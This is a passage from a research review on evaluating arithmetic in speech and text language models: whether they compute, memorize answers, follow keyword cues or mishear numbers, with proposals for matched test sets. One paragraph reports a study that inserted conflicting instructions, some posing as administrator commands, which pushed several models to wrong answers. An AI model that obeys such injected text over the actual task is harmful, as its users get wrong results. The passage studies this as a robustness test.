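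To put all the problems on one scale, they defined arithmetic load as the total number of digits in both numbers times the number of nonzero digits. The load of 47 × 36 is 4 × 4 = 16, because all four digits are nonzero, while the load of 40 × 30 is 4 × 2 = 8. If no digits are zero, the load is 36 for two three-digit numbers and 64 for two four-digit numbers. Long multiplication never needs more single-digit products than a quarter of the load, not counting products with zero. Load ignores carries, but Balter and colleagues report that measures including carries predicted accuracy only slightly better.

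For each model and form of input, they fitted an S-shaped logistic curve that gives the probability of a correct answer as 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁ × load))). Here β₀ sets the accuracy on the easiest problems, and β₁ sets how quickly accuracy falls as load increases. The probability is 50% where the load equals −β₀/β₁.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash with audio, β₀ is 6.73 and β₁ is −0.1246. Multiplying two-digit numbers has a load of 16, so the exponent is −(6.73 − 1.99) = −4.74 and the probability of a correct answer is about 99%. The probability falls to about 90% at load 36 and about 22% at load 64, which corresponds to four-digit numbers.

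These are the loads at which predicted accuracy falls to 50%.

| Model | Numerals | Number words | Image of numerals | Image of number words | Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.4 | 52.6 | 52.9 | 52.6 | 54.0 |
| GPT-4o (audio version for audio) | 53.0 | 52.9 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 51.3 | 49.7 | 49.8 | 49.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 74.2 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 74.3 | not tested |
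| GPT-5.4 | 68.6 | 67.9 | 66.9 | 60.6 | not tested |
| Grok 4.20 | 69.9 | 65.3 | 61.9 | 50.8 | not tested |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy falls to 50% at almost the same load for spoken and written problems. If mishearing caused much of the decline, accuracy would fall sooner on audio, because longer numbers contain more to mishear. Most of the decline must therefore come from something the two forms share. Ultravox fell well short of its matched cascade on the spoken sums in Spoken-MQA. Its result may differ from Gemini's partly because Spoken-MQA uses volunteers' recordings, while Balter and colleagues used controlled audio.

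According to the abstract, models scored above 99% on matched perception checks in every form of input, which would support the same conclusion. But Balter and colleagues give little detail in the body of the paper about how they ran these checks, so the similar curves are better evidence.

They suggest that independent errors roughly account for the decline, but their own fits don't support this. Multiplying two-digit numbers takes four single-digit products, and multiplying four-digit numbers takes 16. If errors were independent, 99% accuracy on two-digit problems would imply accuracy above 95% on four-digit problems, but the fitted curve gives 22%. Carrying and adding up the products take further steps, but the number of steps would have to grow more than a hundredfold to explain the difference. A logistic curve always has a flat top and a steeper middle, so the fit imposes some of this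 shape. Still, the drop resembles the ones that Hou and colleagues and Raju and Netrapalli found in text.

The dependence on load does not by itself show that the models multiply step by step. Low-load problems take fewer steps, but there are also fewer of them to memorize. Only 81 products have the form 300 × 400, for example, and each is a product of two single digits followed by zeros. A model that combined recalled facts with rough estimates would also get worse as the load rose.

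Memory is a less plausible explanation for Gemini 3.1 Pro's results. It made no errors in any form of input up to load 100, which corresponds to two five-digit numbers without zeros. When Balter and colleagues extended the range to 400, it began to fail only at about 360, with problems such as 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. There are about 80 billion billion pairs of ten-digit numbers, too many to memorize, and a rough estimate can't supply all 19 or 20 digits of their product. The model must have used a procedure that works for new operands. It also wrote at least ten times as much as the other models and took over an hour for each form of input, while the others took minutes. The thresholds in the table therefore depend on both how much a model writes and what it can do.

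Balter and colleagues also tried to find out which method models prefer, but only for the two Qwen models and only with text and images. They measured the probability each model assigned to the opening of a solution that worked in columns, split a number into parts (47 × 36 as 40 × 36 + 7 × 36), or rounded and corrected. Both models assigned the highest probability to splitting. However, the wording of an opening is weak evidence about the calculation that follows it. When they trained the smaller model to use one method at a time, 113 answers went from right to wrong and only one from wrong to right. Training it only to imitate the format of worked solutions also lowered its accuracy, so the drop doesn't show that the model had been choosing its methods well.

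### Errors that ignore carries

Sums of the same length can reveal more than sums of different lengths. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which is too small to produce a carry on its own. But the units add up to 12, and the 1 carried from them raises the tens to 10, which produces a carry into the hundreds and gives 402. A model that writes its answer from left to right has to account for both carries before it writes the 4.

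*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) tested text models on five sets of 100 sums of three-digit numbers. The sets differed only in their carries. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B usually got the hundreds digit right when the tens digits alone settled whether there was a carry. They often got it wrong when the tens digits added up to 9, whether a carry came from the units, as in 246 + 155, or not, as in 256 + 142. Llama 3 8B, which writes three digits at a time, made similar errors at the boundary between two groups of three.

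They conclude that the models look only one column ahead and guess when that column adds up to 9. They estimate that this method would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to Gemma's 97.1%, but they treat all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. With random digits, a total of 9 comes up one time in ten, so the method should be right about 95% of the time. Mistral's 94.6% fits this, while Gemma did somewhat better and may use information from later columns. The finding that errors are concentrated in problems where a column adds up to 9 doesn't depend on this estimate.

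A model that looked only one column ahead would have about a 5% chance of error at each column where it needs a carry. It would get about 90% of three-digit sums right and 70% of eight-digit sums. Random slips at the same rate would produce the same curve, so accuracy by length can't distinguish one-column lookahead from random slips. The controlled sets can distinguish them because random slips would not be more common in columns that add up to 9.

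The method would work well with speech because a listener is no more likely to mishear 147 + 255 than 147 + 235. Hearing errors should therefore be about equally common in sums with and without a long carry. If a speech language model failed mainly on sums with a long carry, the cause would almost certainly be an error in its calculation.

A model can make such errors even if it uses the later columns. According to *The Shape of Addition* (2026), a model estimates the carry into a column from the columns to its right, and noise distorts the estimate. In Bolton and colleagues' formula, the total of the next column is divided by 10, the one after that by 100, and so on. For the hundreds in 147 + 255, the estimate is 9/10 + 12/100 = 1.02. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1, but a little noise can push the estimate below 1, and the carry is lost. For 147 + 293, the estimate is 13/10 +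 10/100 = 1.40, so it would take much more noise to lose the carry.

Looking only one column ahead amounts to following a cue, since knowing that the tens add up to 9 doesn't determine the carry. A noisy estimate uses all the columns, as the rule requires, but isn't precise enough. An experimenter could distinguish the two explanations by keeping the sum of the tens at 9 and varying the units. A model that looks only one column ahead should do equally badly whatever the units are, while one that makes a noisy estimate should do worst when the units add up to about 9 or 10, where the estimate is closest to 1, and better when they add up to 0 or 18.

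This applies only to addition. When Bolton and colleagues fitted the noisy-carry formula to multiplication errors, it fit worse than a flat line. They did find that when Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the correct one 93% of the time, against 44% by chance. Llama and Gemma models of similar size did not show this pattern.

### Drops just past familiar lengths

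A sharp drop in accuracy is much more informative if it comes just past the longest numbers in the training data. Research on whether models can handle longer problems than they were trained on, known as length generalization, predates speech language models. Studies from 2022 reported that text models lose accuracy on numbers longer than those in their training data. However, Maltoni and Ferrara (2023), in *Arithmetic with Language Models*, trained a small model to add and multiply binary numbers and found that it generalized beyond its training data. They chose binary because a tiny change in the input can change much of the output, so a model can't succeed by blending the answers to similar problems.

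In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) controlled the training lengths directly by training several text models on 50,000 arithmetic problems each, with numbers up to a fixed length. They then tested the models on sums with slightly longer numbers. These are some of their results, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Longest numbers in training | Up to that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
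|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column markers | 20 digits | 91.8 | 72.9 | 34.2 |

Accumulated noise can't easily explain these drops. Lucie-7B was nearly perfect on numbers of up to 30 digits, so noise should have made it only slightly worse at 31 or 32. The length at which accuracy drops also varies with the training data, and is 7 digits for one model and 31 for another.

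These results are not a sign of memorized answers either. With 50,000 examples, Lucie-7B can have seen only a tiny fraction of the possible 30-digit sums, yet it got nearly all new ones right. It had learned something general about adding numbers of familiar lengths, but this did not extend to longer numbers.

Outsiders don't know which digit lengths most speech language models were trained on. An experimenter could control the range by training one copy of an open model on spoken sums of up to four digits and another on sums of up to six. If accuracy dropped at five digits for the first copy and at seven for the second, the training range would be the likely cause.

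Even then, it would be unclear what the model had failed to learn. Barman and colleagues point out that a longer number tests both whether the model can represent the number, including which digit belongs in which column, and whether it can apply the rule for adding. In the last row of the table, adding column markers raised accuracy on the longest sums from zero to 34%, although the markers give only the place of each digit and contain nothing about carrying. At least part of the original failure therefore seems to have come from losing track of the columns. The markers may also have helped the model learn a better rule during training, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two abilities.

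They also probed Llama-3.2-1B's internal state for information about the numbers. Extra training made the last digit of the sum much easier to read from that state, but accuracy still collapsed on longer numbers. They take this to show that a good representation isn't enough. But the probing only used numbers up to 999, so it can't show whether the model still represented 16-digit numbers properly.

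When problems are spoken, mishearing is another possible cause of errors. A six-digit number may be the first in which the model has to interpret "hundred" twice, once for the thousands and once for the rest. If a speech language model got five-digit sums right and six-digit sums wrong, it might have misheard the number, put its digits in the wrong places, or lacked a rule for adding at that length.

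### Finite tests and more than one rule

Barman and colleagues also make a philosophical argument, taken from Saul Kripke's reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein, that would apply even if hearing and representation were perfect. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57 and now works out 68 + 57 = 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every earlier answer fits quus as well as plus, so those answers don't show that 125 is the right way to continue and 5 is wrong.

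A model that gets every sum of up to six digits right may be adding, or it may be following a rule that gives the same answers as addition up to six digits and different ones beyond that. Testing it on seven-digit sums only moves the point where the two rules could diverge. Barman and colleagues conclude that high accuracy on new data, even data quite unlike the training set, doesn't establish that a model has learned the rule.

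One could object that this is equally true of people. Kripke answers that a community keeps correcting its members, and that this practice makes one continuation right. Barman and colleagues respond that a model is checked only against a benchmark, a fixed record of judgments about particular cases. That is true of Spoken-MQA, but a digit-length test doesn't have to be fixed. An experimenter can draw new numbers of any length after training ends and work out the correct answers using the rules of arithmetic.

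They propose testing separately whether a model can state a general rule and whether it can apply one repeatedly. In one experiment, they gave models a written procedure for adding column by column. Qwen3-32B got 90% of five-digit sums right and 39% of 35-digit sums. Only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit answers included a correct record of the steps, so the decline doesn't measure how well it followed the procedure.

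The argument is strongest against the claim that a model can add numbers of any length. No finite test could establish that, and no physical machine could do it. A claim about whole numbers of up to eight digits is easier to defend, because the test can sample from the whole range. The model could still fail on a few unusual pairs that the sample missed, but the sample limits how common such pairs can be. If a model adds 300 randomly chosen pairs of eight-digit numbers without error, its true error rate at that length is very probably below 1%.

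## Splitting problems by task type

A task-type split compares a model's accuracy on bare arithmetic with its accuracy on word problems. If both sets contain the same numbers and operations, any gap comes from the way the question presents the calculation. Spoken-MQA's sets differ in numbers, operations and voices, so an experimenter has to build new sets to isolate the effect of a word problem's story.

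Suppose a model picks the right calculation for a story problem with probability s and carries out a calculation correctly with probability a. A bare arithmetic problem gives the calculation, so the model's accuracy on it is a. Its accuracy on story problems is s × a, which is at most a. If s is 95% and a is 90%, the model gets 90% of the bare arithmetic problems right and about 86% of the story problems. A model that computes its answers should therefore do better on bare arithmetic, and the size of the gap indicates how often it sets up the wrong calculation.

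Better performance on the stories is harder to explain. Suppose a model gets 70% of the sums right but 88% of the stories that contain the same sums. Even if it always picks the right calculation, it must have reached the answer some other way in at least 18 of the 30 cases per hundred where it fails on the bare sum. In general, if a is the accuracy on bare sums and w the accuracy on stories, that share is at least (w − a)/(1 − a), which is 60% here.

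The other route could be recalling the whole problem and its answer. But the extra words may simply help the model recognize the numbers, or a story may prompt it to write out steps that it skips for a short sum.

Writing out steps can greatly improve a model's accuracy, especially on calculation. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, gave Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models typed problems in four forms. For a problem in which Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes, the models had to give her earnings, calculate 12 × (50/60) without the story, write that expression without calculating it, or write the expression for a version with x dollars and y minutes. Without written steps, the models were better at writing expressions than at calculating them. Letting four of the models write out steps raised accuracy by an average of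 59 points on calculating the bare expressions, but by only 18 points on writing expressions with numbers and 7 points on writing them with letters.

A model that writes out steps for stories but answers bare sums immediately could therefore do better on the stories without using any surface cue. Experimenters can prevent this by asking for the same kind of answer to both, either the number alone or full working, and checking that the model complied. The version with letters is also useful on its own, because a model can't solve a story about x and y by recalling a number.

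### Why a keyword is not enough

A keyword can indicate that a problem calls for addition, but it can't supply the answer. A rough estimate doesn't help much either. If the answer is 43, a model that could only narrow it to a whole number from 39 to 47 would guess right one time in nine. Ultravox gets almost nine in ten of Spoken-MQA's single-step problems exactly right, so it must have calculated or memorized most of the answers.

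Wei and colleagues suspected speech models of "superficial pattern matching". That is a good description of the solvers that Patel and colleagues tested, because those solvers only had to write an equation, but a poor one of a model that has to produce the number itself.

A model can also combine keywords and calculation. If it adds because the problem contains the word "more" and gets the sum right, it has used a surface cue to choose the operation and may have used exact computation to carry it out. When the cue is misleading, the model's answer will be wrong even though its addition is correct.

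The best argument for the cue explanation is that the model has memorized the answers, which is plausible for public problems with small, familiar numbers. A model that has memorized that 26 plus 17 is 43 should get both the bare sum and the story problem right, while one that has memorized the whole problem about Bobby's candy can answer the story and still fail on the sum. Of the two, only memorizing whole problems predicts better results on stories than on the same sums, and it should no longer help once the numbers change.

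### Building matched questions

A matched set is a family of questions that have the same numbers, voice and answer format and differ only in framing.

| Spoken question | Right answer | Answer if "more" triggers addition |
|---|---|---|
| What is 26 plus 17? | 43 | No keyword |
| Bobby and Ann like candy. What is 26 plus 17? | 43 | No keyword |
| Bobby ate 26 pieces of candy, then 17 more. How many did he eat? | 43 | 43 |
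| Bobby ate 26 pieces. Ann ate 17 more than Bobby. How many did Ann eat? | 43 | 43 |
| Bobby ate 26 pieces, 17 more than Ann. How many did Ann eat? | 9 | 43 |
| Bobby ate 26 pieces. Ann ate 17 fewer than Bobby. How many did Ann eat? | 9 | No keyword |
| What is 26 minus 17? | 9 | No keyword |

The basic comparison is between the plain sum and the story about Bobby's 17 extra pieces. The sum preceded by a sentence about candy is a control, because the sentence adds speech without hinting at the operation. If that sentence alone improves accuracy, the model didn't need the story to interpret the numbers.

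The question in which Bobby ate 17 more than Ann can show whether a model relies on the keyword "more". If a model answers 43, the sum of the two numbers, but gets both "26 minus 17" and "17 fewer than Bobby" right, it can subtract and handle a comparison. The word "more" is then the likely cause of the error. If it also answers 43 when Ann ate 17 fewer, it may add any two numbers in a story. An answer of 11 would suggest that it subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

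A reply of 43 can show that the model used the wrong operation, but it also shows that the model can produce the sum of 26 and 17. This makes it more likely that the model can add, which weakens the question as evidence that the model doesn't compute.

"Than" and "then" sound almost the same in speech, so a model may mistake "17 more than Ann" for "17 more, then Ann", which would make adding reasonable. The experimenter can reword the sentence as "which was 17 more than Ann ate" and also give the model a typed copy. If the model answers 9, the result of subtracting, to the typed copy but 43, the result of adding, to the recording, it may have misheard "than".

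Some questions should include a word that suggests the opposite of the correct operation. If Bobby ate 17 pieces, 9 fewer than Ann, then Ann ate 26, but a model that treats "fewer" as a signal to subtract will answer 8. Without such questions, a model that subtracts whenever a question contains "fewer" would appear to understand these comparisons.

The numbers should also be chosen so that a model can't get the right answer by repeating one of them, as it could with 34 and 17, whose difference is 17. With 26 and 17, the sum is 43, the difference is 9 and the product is 442, so the reply usually shows which operation the model used. The stories should also be new, so Bobby's candy problem can serve only as an illustration.

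Because each story has a matching sum, the experimenter can count the families in which the model gets only one of the two right. Suppose it gets only the story right in 30 of 200 families and only the sum right in 10. If the framing made no difference, these counts should be about equal. The difference divided by the square root of the total is 20/√40, or about 3.2. A difference this large would happen by chance less than once in 500 trials. The 160 families where both answers are right or both are wrong don't affect this calculation.

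### Problems with the question removed

Researchers have run several tests of this kind on typed word problems, starting with solvers much weaker than today's models. Patel and colleagues first deleted the question from each problem, leaving only the story. The best solver still produced the right equation for 77.7% of the problems in MAWPS, a standard collection, compared with 88.7% with the question. In ASDiv-A, another standard collection, it was right on 64.4% without the question and 82.2% with it.

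They then built SVAMP from 100 single-operation problems in ASDiv-A. Colleagues wrote variations that asked a different question, changed the facts so that a different calculation was needed, or only reordered the problem or added irrelevant information. In one problem, Jack had 8 pens and Mary had 5, and Jack gave Mary 3. The original asks how many Jack has now, and a variation asks how many Mary has. The answer changes from 5 to 8, although the numbers and the word "gave" stay the same.

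The best solver got 43.8% of the resulting 1,000 problems right. The solver without access to word order got 18.3%, down from 77.9% on MAWPS. That is not far above the 11.7% it would have scored by always using the most common form of equation, so keyword matching largely fails on SVAMP.

In the review by Strohmaier and colleagues, current language models performed exceptionally well on problems that need only a simple calculation with the given numbers. OpenAI's o3 got a perfect score on a selection from PISA, the international school survey, on which 15-year-olds had averaged 41%. The models did worse on problems that require some sense of the real situation.

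Even so, Sun, Dai and colleagues found in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) that models still answer many GSM8K problems correctly when the question is missing. They removed the last sentence from each problem and tested 13 models. GPT-4o got 36.6% right, o3 35.2% and the weakest, Gemma-2-2B, 20.2%. Sun and colleagues take this as a sign of memorized answers or complex pattern matching, partly because the models' reasoning was the same as when they had the question.

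But a model could also predict the question. In one story, Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and increases its value by 150%. Most readers would expect a question about his profit. A model that predicted this would reason as it did when someone asked the question.

The scores fit the idea that the models guess the missing question fairly well. Without the question, every model scored between 30% and 40% of what it scored with it, although the models came from five developers and ranged from small to very large. We would expect this if about a third of the stories have an obvious question. If the models were reciting memorized answers, we would expect more variation, because their training data differ. This isn't conclusive, since they may all have trained on copies of GSM8K. A cleaner test would remove the question from stories with new numbers, so that the models have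 no memorized answer to recite.

### Familiar stories with new numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which the names and numbers can vary. They generated 50 versions of each, with rules that kept the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number of people. They tested 25 models, giving them eight worked examples and having them write out their steps. The table gives some of the results as percentages of correct answers, along with results for a version that adds an irrelevant clause.

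| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 82.1 | 22.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.0 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original problems was well above the average for the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest contamination as one explanation. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers, which we would also expect if the models remembered some answers.

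The evidence for a drop is weaker than it looks. Each original score comes from only 100 problems, so a score of 87% has a margin of error of nearly seven points. Mirzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that their critics prefer. Changing the numbers also produced more three-digit answers. Two of the models were checked on addition and were almost perfect up to four digits, so larger numbers probably explain little of the drop in text. They could matter more for a speech model that is weak at arithmetic.

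The small size of the drop is better evidence about memorization than the fact that accuracy dropped. If a model had memorized most of the original answers and couldn't calculate them, its accuracy would fall sharply when the numbers changed. Gemma-2-9B lost eight points and Llama 3 8B lost none. Ultravox uses Llama 3.1 8B, a later version of the same model, so memorized answers probably don't account for much of its success on the GSM8K problems in Spoken-MQA. This experiment doesn't cover the single-step problems, which come from other collections.

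Newer models lose very little accuracy when problems are altered. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems, and accuracy fell from 97.9% to 96.6%. In 18 pairs the model got only the original right, and in 5 it got only the altered version right. All the pairs derive from the same 100 problems, so a few difficult ones could account for much of the difference.

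Kutakh also had the model write a Python program for each problem and let a computer run it. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points, slightly more than before. The computer doesn't make arithmetic mistakes, so the model must have written the wrong calculation. Arithmetic errors therefore can't explain this drop, though Cheng and colleagues argue that they may explain why models do worse on altered problems.

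Wrong answers can reveal memorization more directly than average scores. Suppose the experimenter changes Bobby's 26 and 17 to 38 and 25. The calculation should be about as hard as before, because the new pair has the same number of digits and also needs one carry. The right answer is now 63, and a model that drops the carry will output 53. An output of 43, the answer to the original problem, would be hard to explain unless the model had memorized that problem.

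Another approach is to leave out a number altogether, as Golsefid (2026) did in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* with the same 100 problems that underlie the GSM-Symbolic templates. In 92% to 95% of cases, the four models tested responded that information was missing, even though the prompt asked for a numerical answer. A model with a strong memory of the original problem might have given the old answer anyway. These models may still have memorized some of the answers, but they evidently did not produce them automatically.

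Researchers can avoid templates by writing new problems in the style of an old collection. Mirzadeh and colleagues describe one such set, GSM1K, which its makers had kept private. But the new problems may be slightly harder or easier than the old ones, whereas a template keeps the story fixed.

### Details that don't belong

The right-hand column of the table shows much larger drops. For this version, Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that seems relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

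As in the question about Ann's candy, a phrase suggests an operation that the problem doesn't require. The models followed that cue when setting up the problem, but they then calculated correctly, since 88 − 5 is 83 and 44 + 58 + 83 is 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models' reasoning is mostly pattern matching. That may well be right for the subtraction of the small kiwis, but these answers give no reason to doubt that the models can add.

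Some of the added clauses may also invite a misunderstanding. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate 3 loaves of sourdough and 2 muffins". People don't usually mention such a plan for no reason, so a helpful listener might assume that the donated items shouldn't count. The large drops therefore probably result from both keyword matching and attempts to make sense of an odd question.

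Sun and colleagues inserted sentences unrelated to the problem. In the story about Josh's house, they added "He runs 60 meters each sprint" or, as a control without numbers, "He keeps running to exercise." The number of inserted sentences ranged from one to twice the number in the original problem. Here are some results on GSM8K, as percentages of correct answers.

| Model | Original | One sentence with numbers | Twice the problem's length, with numbers | Twice the problem's length, no numbers |
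|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 93.9 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.4 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 95.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.1 | 84.5 | 67.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.3 | 71.3 | 32.1 | 70.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.0 | 61.6 | 48.3 | 66.3 |

The larger commercial models lost only a few points. The smaller ones lost far more when the extra sentences contained numbers, so length alone can't explain the drop. A number's presence seems to act as a cue to use it in the calculation. That cue is usually reliable in school problems, which seldom include irrelevant numbers.

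The small models matter here because speech language models often build on them. MERaLiON's M2-AL, for example, uses a version of Gemma-2-9B as its text model. A spoken test would need the sentences without numbers, because every extra sentence also makes the audio longer.

Golsefid added irrelevant but plausible sentences to the 100 original problems, and the results were more mixed. The scores give more weight to problems whose text changed more. OpenAI's o4-mini went from 98.0% to 96.6% and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 94%, but GPT-4o-mini fell from 89.3% to 68.3%. Phi-4-mini, the text model inside Phi-4-Multimodal, scored 72.3% before and 72.9% after. Its predecessor, Phi-3.5-mini, had lost 60 points when Mirzadeh and colleagues added their clauses, but those clauses suggest a particular operation, so Phi-4-mini may have faced an easier test.

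Golsefid also added instructions that conflicted with the problem, from mild suggestions to supposed commands from an administrator. GPT-4o-mini fell below 80% of its normal accuracy once the added text hinted at the wrong operation. Phi-4-mini fell that far only when the text was a command that claimed authority, and o4-mini and Gemini only when the command supposedly came from an administrator. A hint from a user isn't quite the same as a keyword in a story, because the model may treat the hint as a request.

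### One changed phrase

Changing a phrase so that a familiar method no longer works has caused much larger failures. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, collected 158 typed puzzles in Chinese, most of them at elementary-school level, and changed a key condition in each. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after about 2.3 hours (300/130). In the altered version, they drive away from each other and never meet.

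OpenAI's o1 scored 86.1% on the original puzzles and 29.9% on the altered ones, while DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%. The models might have mistaken the changes for typing errors, so Yan and colleagues added a note saying that the puzzles were correct and that the model should follow the literal wording. The note raised o1's score to 41.0% and DeepSeek-R1's to 26.3%, so mistaking the changes for typing errors can explain only part of the drop.

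These puzzles are harder for a model than the problem about Ann's candy. Yan and colleagues chose well-known puzzles and looked for changes that would make the usual solution fail. Of the altered versions, 32 have no solution. GPT-4o graded the answers because many weren't numbers. The results show that models in early 2025 often applied a familiar method to a problem it no longer fitted, but not that they had memorized the numerical answers. Yan and colleagues told their annotators not to change only the numbers, because language models handle such changes well.

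Golsefid found a similar weakness a year later. When the premise of a problem was impossible, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini objected in only 7% to 8% of cases and otherwise did the arithmetic. Phi-4-mini objected in 47%. The models were asked for a number, which may have discouraged objections, but the same models had still pointed out missing information. None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, so they don't show whether those models make such mistakes.

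### The missing spoken tests

A brief search found no spoken versions of these tests, and no results for speech language models on GSM-Symbolic's altered numbers, its irrelevant clauses, or matched questions like those about Bobby and Ann. Spoken-MQA includes SVAMP problems but doesn't score them separately, and its stories keep their original numbers.

The closest existing work varies the sound and keeps the problem the same. *VoxEval* (2025) has six synthetic voices read the same general-knowledge questions to see whether accuracy depends on the speaker. *When Silence Matters* (2025) gives models written reasoning problems together with five seconds of silence, synthetic noise or everyday sounds, and counts how often the irrelevant audio changes an answer. Both test robustness, but neither can show whether the word "more" makes a model add.

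*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?*, the source of the earlier example of the two DVDs, examined 20 typed GSM8K problems that Llama 3.1 8B solved in tidy text but failed when they were reworded in the style of casual speech. The rewording had changed the meaning of three of them. The failures came mainly from misreading the problem, not from bad arithmetic. In one, a woman was giving her four children books, but the model took the amounts to be dollars. Removing all capitals and punctuation from the tidy text made almost no difference, so the run-on phrasing seems to have been responsible.

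An experimenter who records SVAMP or GSM-Symbolic should therefore read the original sentences aloud, not retell them conversationally, so that the phrasing doesn't change along with the medium. The underlying text model should also answer the same questions in typed form, to show whether a speech model that says Ann ate 43 pieces inherited the mistake from the text model.

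## Separating mishearing from miscalculating

If a speech language model is asked "what is 892 minus 161" and answers 721 instead of 731, it may have misheard 892 as 882 and subtracted correctly, or it may have heard 892 and made a mistake in the tens column. An experimenter can narrow down the cause by giving the model the same problem in several forms and checking in which ones the error disappears.

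### Repeating, typing and transcribing

The procedure starts with a perception check, in which the model receives the same recording but is told only to write down the two numbers and the operation. It should be told to write the numbers as digits, and a reply should count as correct only if every digit matches, since one wrong digit is enough to make the answer wrong. Balter and colleagues report that models passed more than 99% of such checks in their multiplication tests.

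A failed check doesn't always mean that the model misheard. In *RSA-Bench*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked eleven audio models to transcribe clear recordings of read English and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. GPT-4o-Audio had an error rate of 50%, yet it solved 93% of a sample of problems from Spoken-MQA. It can't have misheard half the words in ordinary speech, so it was probably doing something other than plain transcription. In heavy noise, some models commented on the recording or repeated a single word endlessly. Experimenters should therefore read the failed replies as well as count them.

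Next, the model gets the same problem in typed form, once in numerals ("892 minus 161") and once in number words ("eight hundred ninety-two minus one hundred sixty-one"). Both versions remove the sound, but only the second keeps the numbers worded as they are spoken. This difference matters because some text models calculate less accurately from number words than from numerals. The original text model should also answer the typed problems for comparison.

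Finally, a matched cascade answers from the same recording.

| From | To | What a drop in accuracy suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Original text model, numerals | Speech model, numerals | The speech training damaged the model's arithmetic |
| Speech model, numerals | Speech model, number words | The model has trouble turning words into digits |
| Speech model, number words | Speech model, recording | The model misheard, or can't calculate with the spoken form |
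| Original text model, numerals | Matched cascade, recording | The recogniser made mistakes that changed the answer |
| Matched cascade, recording | Speech model, recording | Something goes wrong on the direct path from sound to answer |

The comparison in the last row needs the most care. Hsu and colleagues found that a cascade scored 7.5 points higher than Qwen2.5-Omni on spoken reasoning puzzles but 11 points lower on spoken exam questions from many subjects. They point out that a cascade introduces recognition errors and also changes the format in which the text model receives a question, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to either alone. Bare sums have no answer options to garble, but a recogniser can still write the same number in different ways.

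The results are most useful when the experimenter compares them sum by sum. Suppose a model answers 130 of 200 spoken sums correctly, repeats the numbers correctly for 190 of them, and answers 180 correctly in typed form. Of its 70 wrong spoken answers, at most 10 can be for sums it failed to repeat, and at most 20 for sums it also gets wrong in typed form. So for at least 40 sums, the model can repeat the numbers and do the calculation but still gets the spoken sum wrong.

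### Numbers a model can repeat but not use

Repeating a number is easier than calculating with it. A model can write "892" piece by piece, attending to one stretch of the audio at a time, but to answer 731 directly, it has to combine digits from both numbers before it writes anything. Writing "892" during the perception check may also give the model something it lacked before, an ordinary written token to calculate with. Passing the check therefore shows that the model can recover the number from the audio, but not that it had the number in a usable form when it calculated its answer.

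The best evidence that mishearing and miscalculating can occur separately comes from logic puzzles. In *Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni and Phi-4-Multimodal 250 chains of statements such as "Yolanda says Shenna tells the truth" and asked whether the last person was truthful. The models got 86.8% and 91.6% right when the puzzles were typed but only 52.8% and 50.8% when they were spoken, about the same as guessing.

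To test whether misheard names were responsible, they replaced every name in the typed puzzles with a random string. This lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's accuracy by only 3.6 points, a small part of the 34-point gap. They conclude that the models heard the statements but lost track of who had said what. When the models were told to list the people and their claims before reasoning, their accuracy from speech rose to 69.2% and 75.2%. Allowing longer replies without these instructions made almost no difference.

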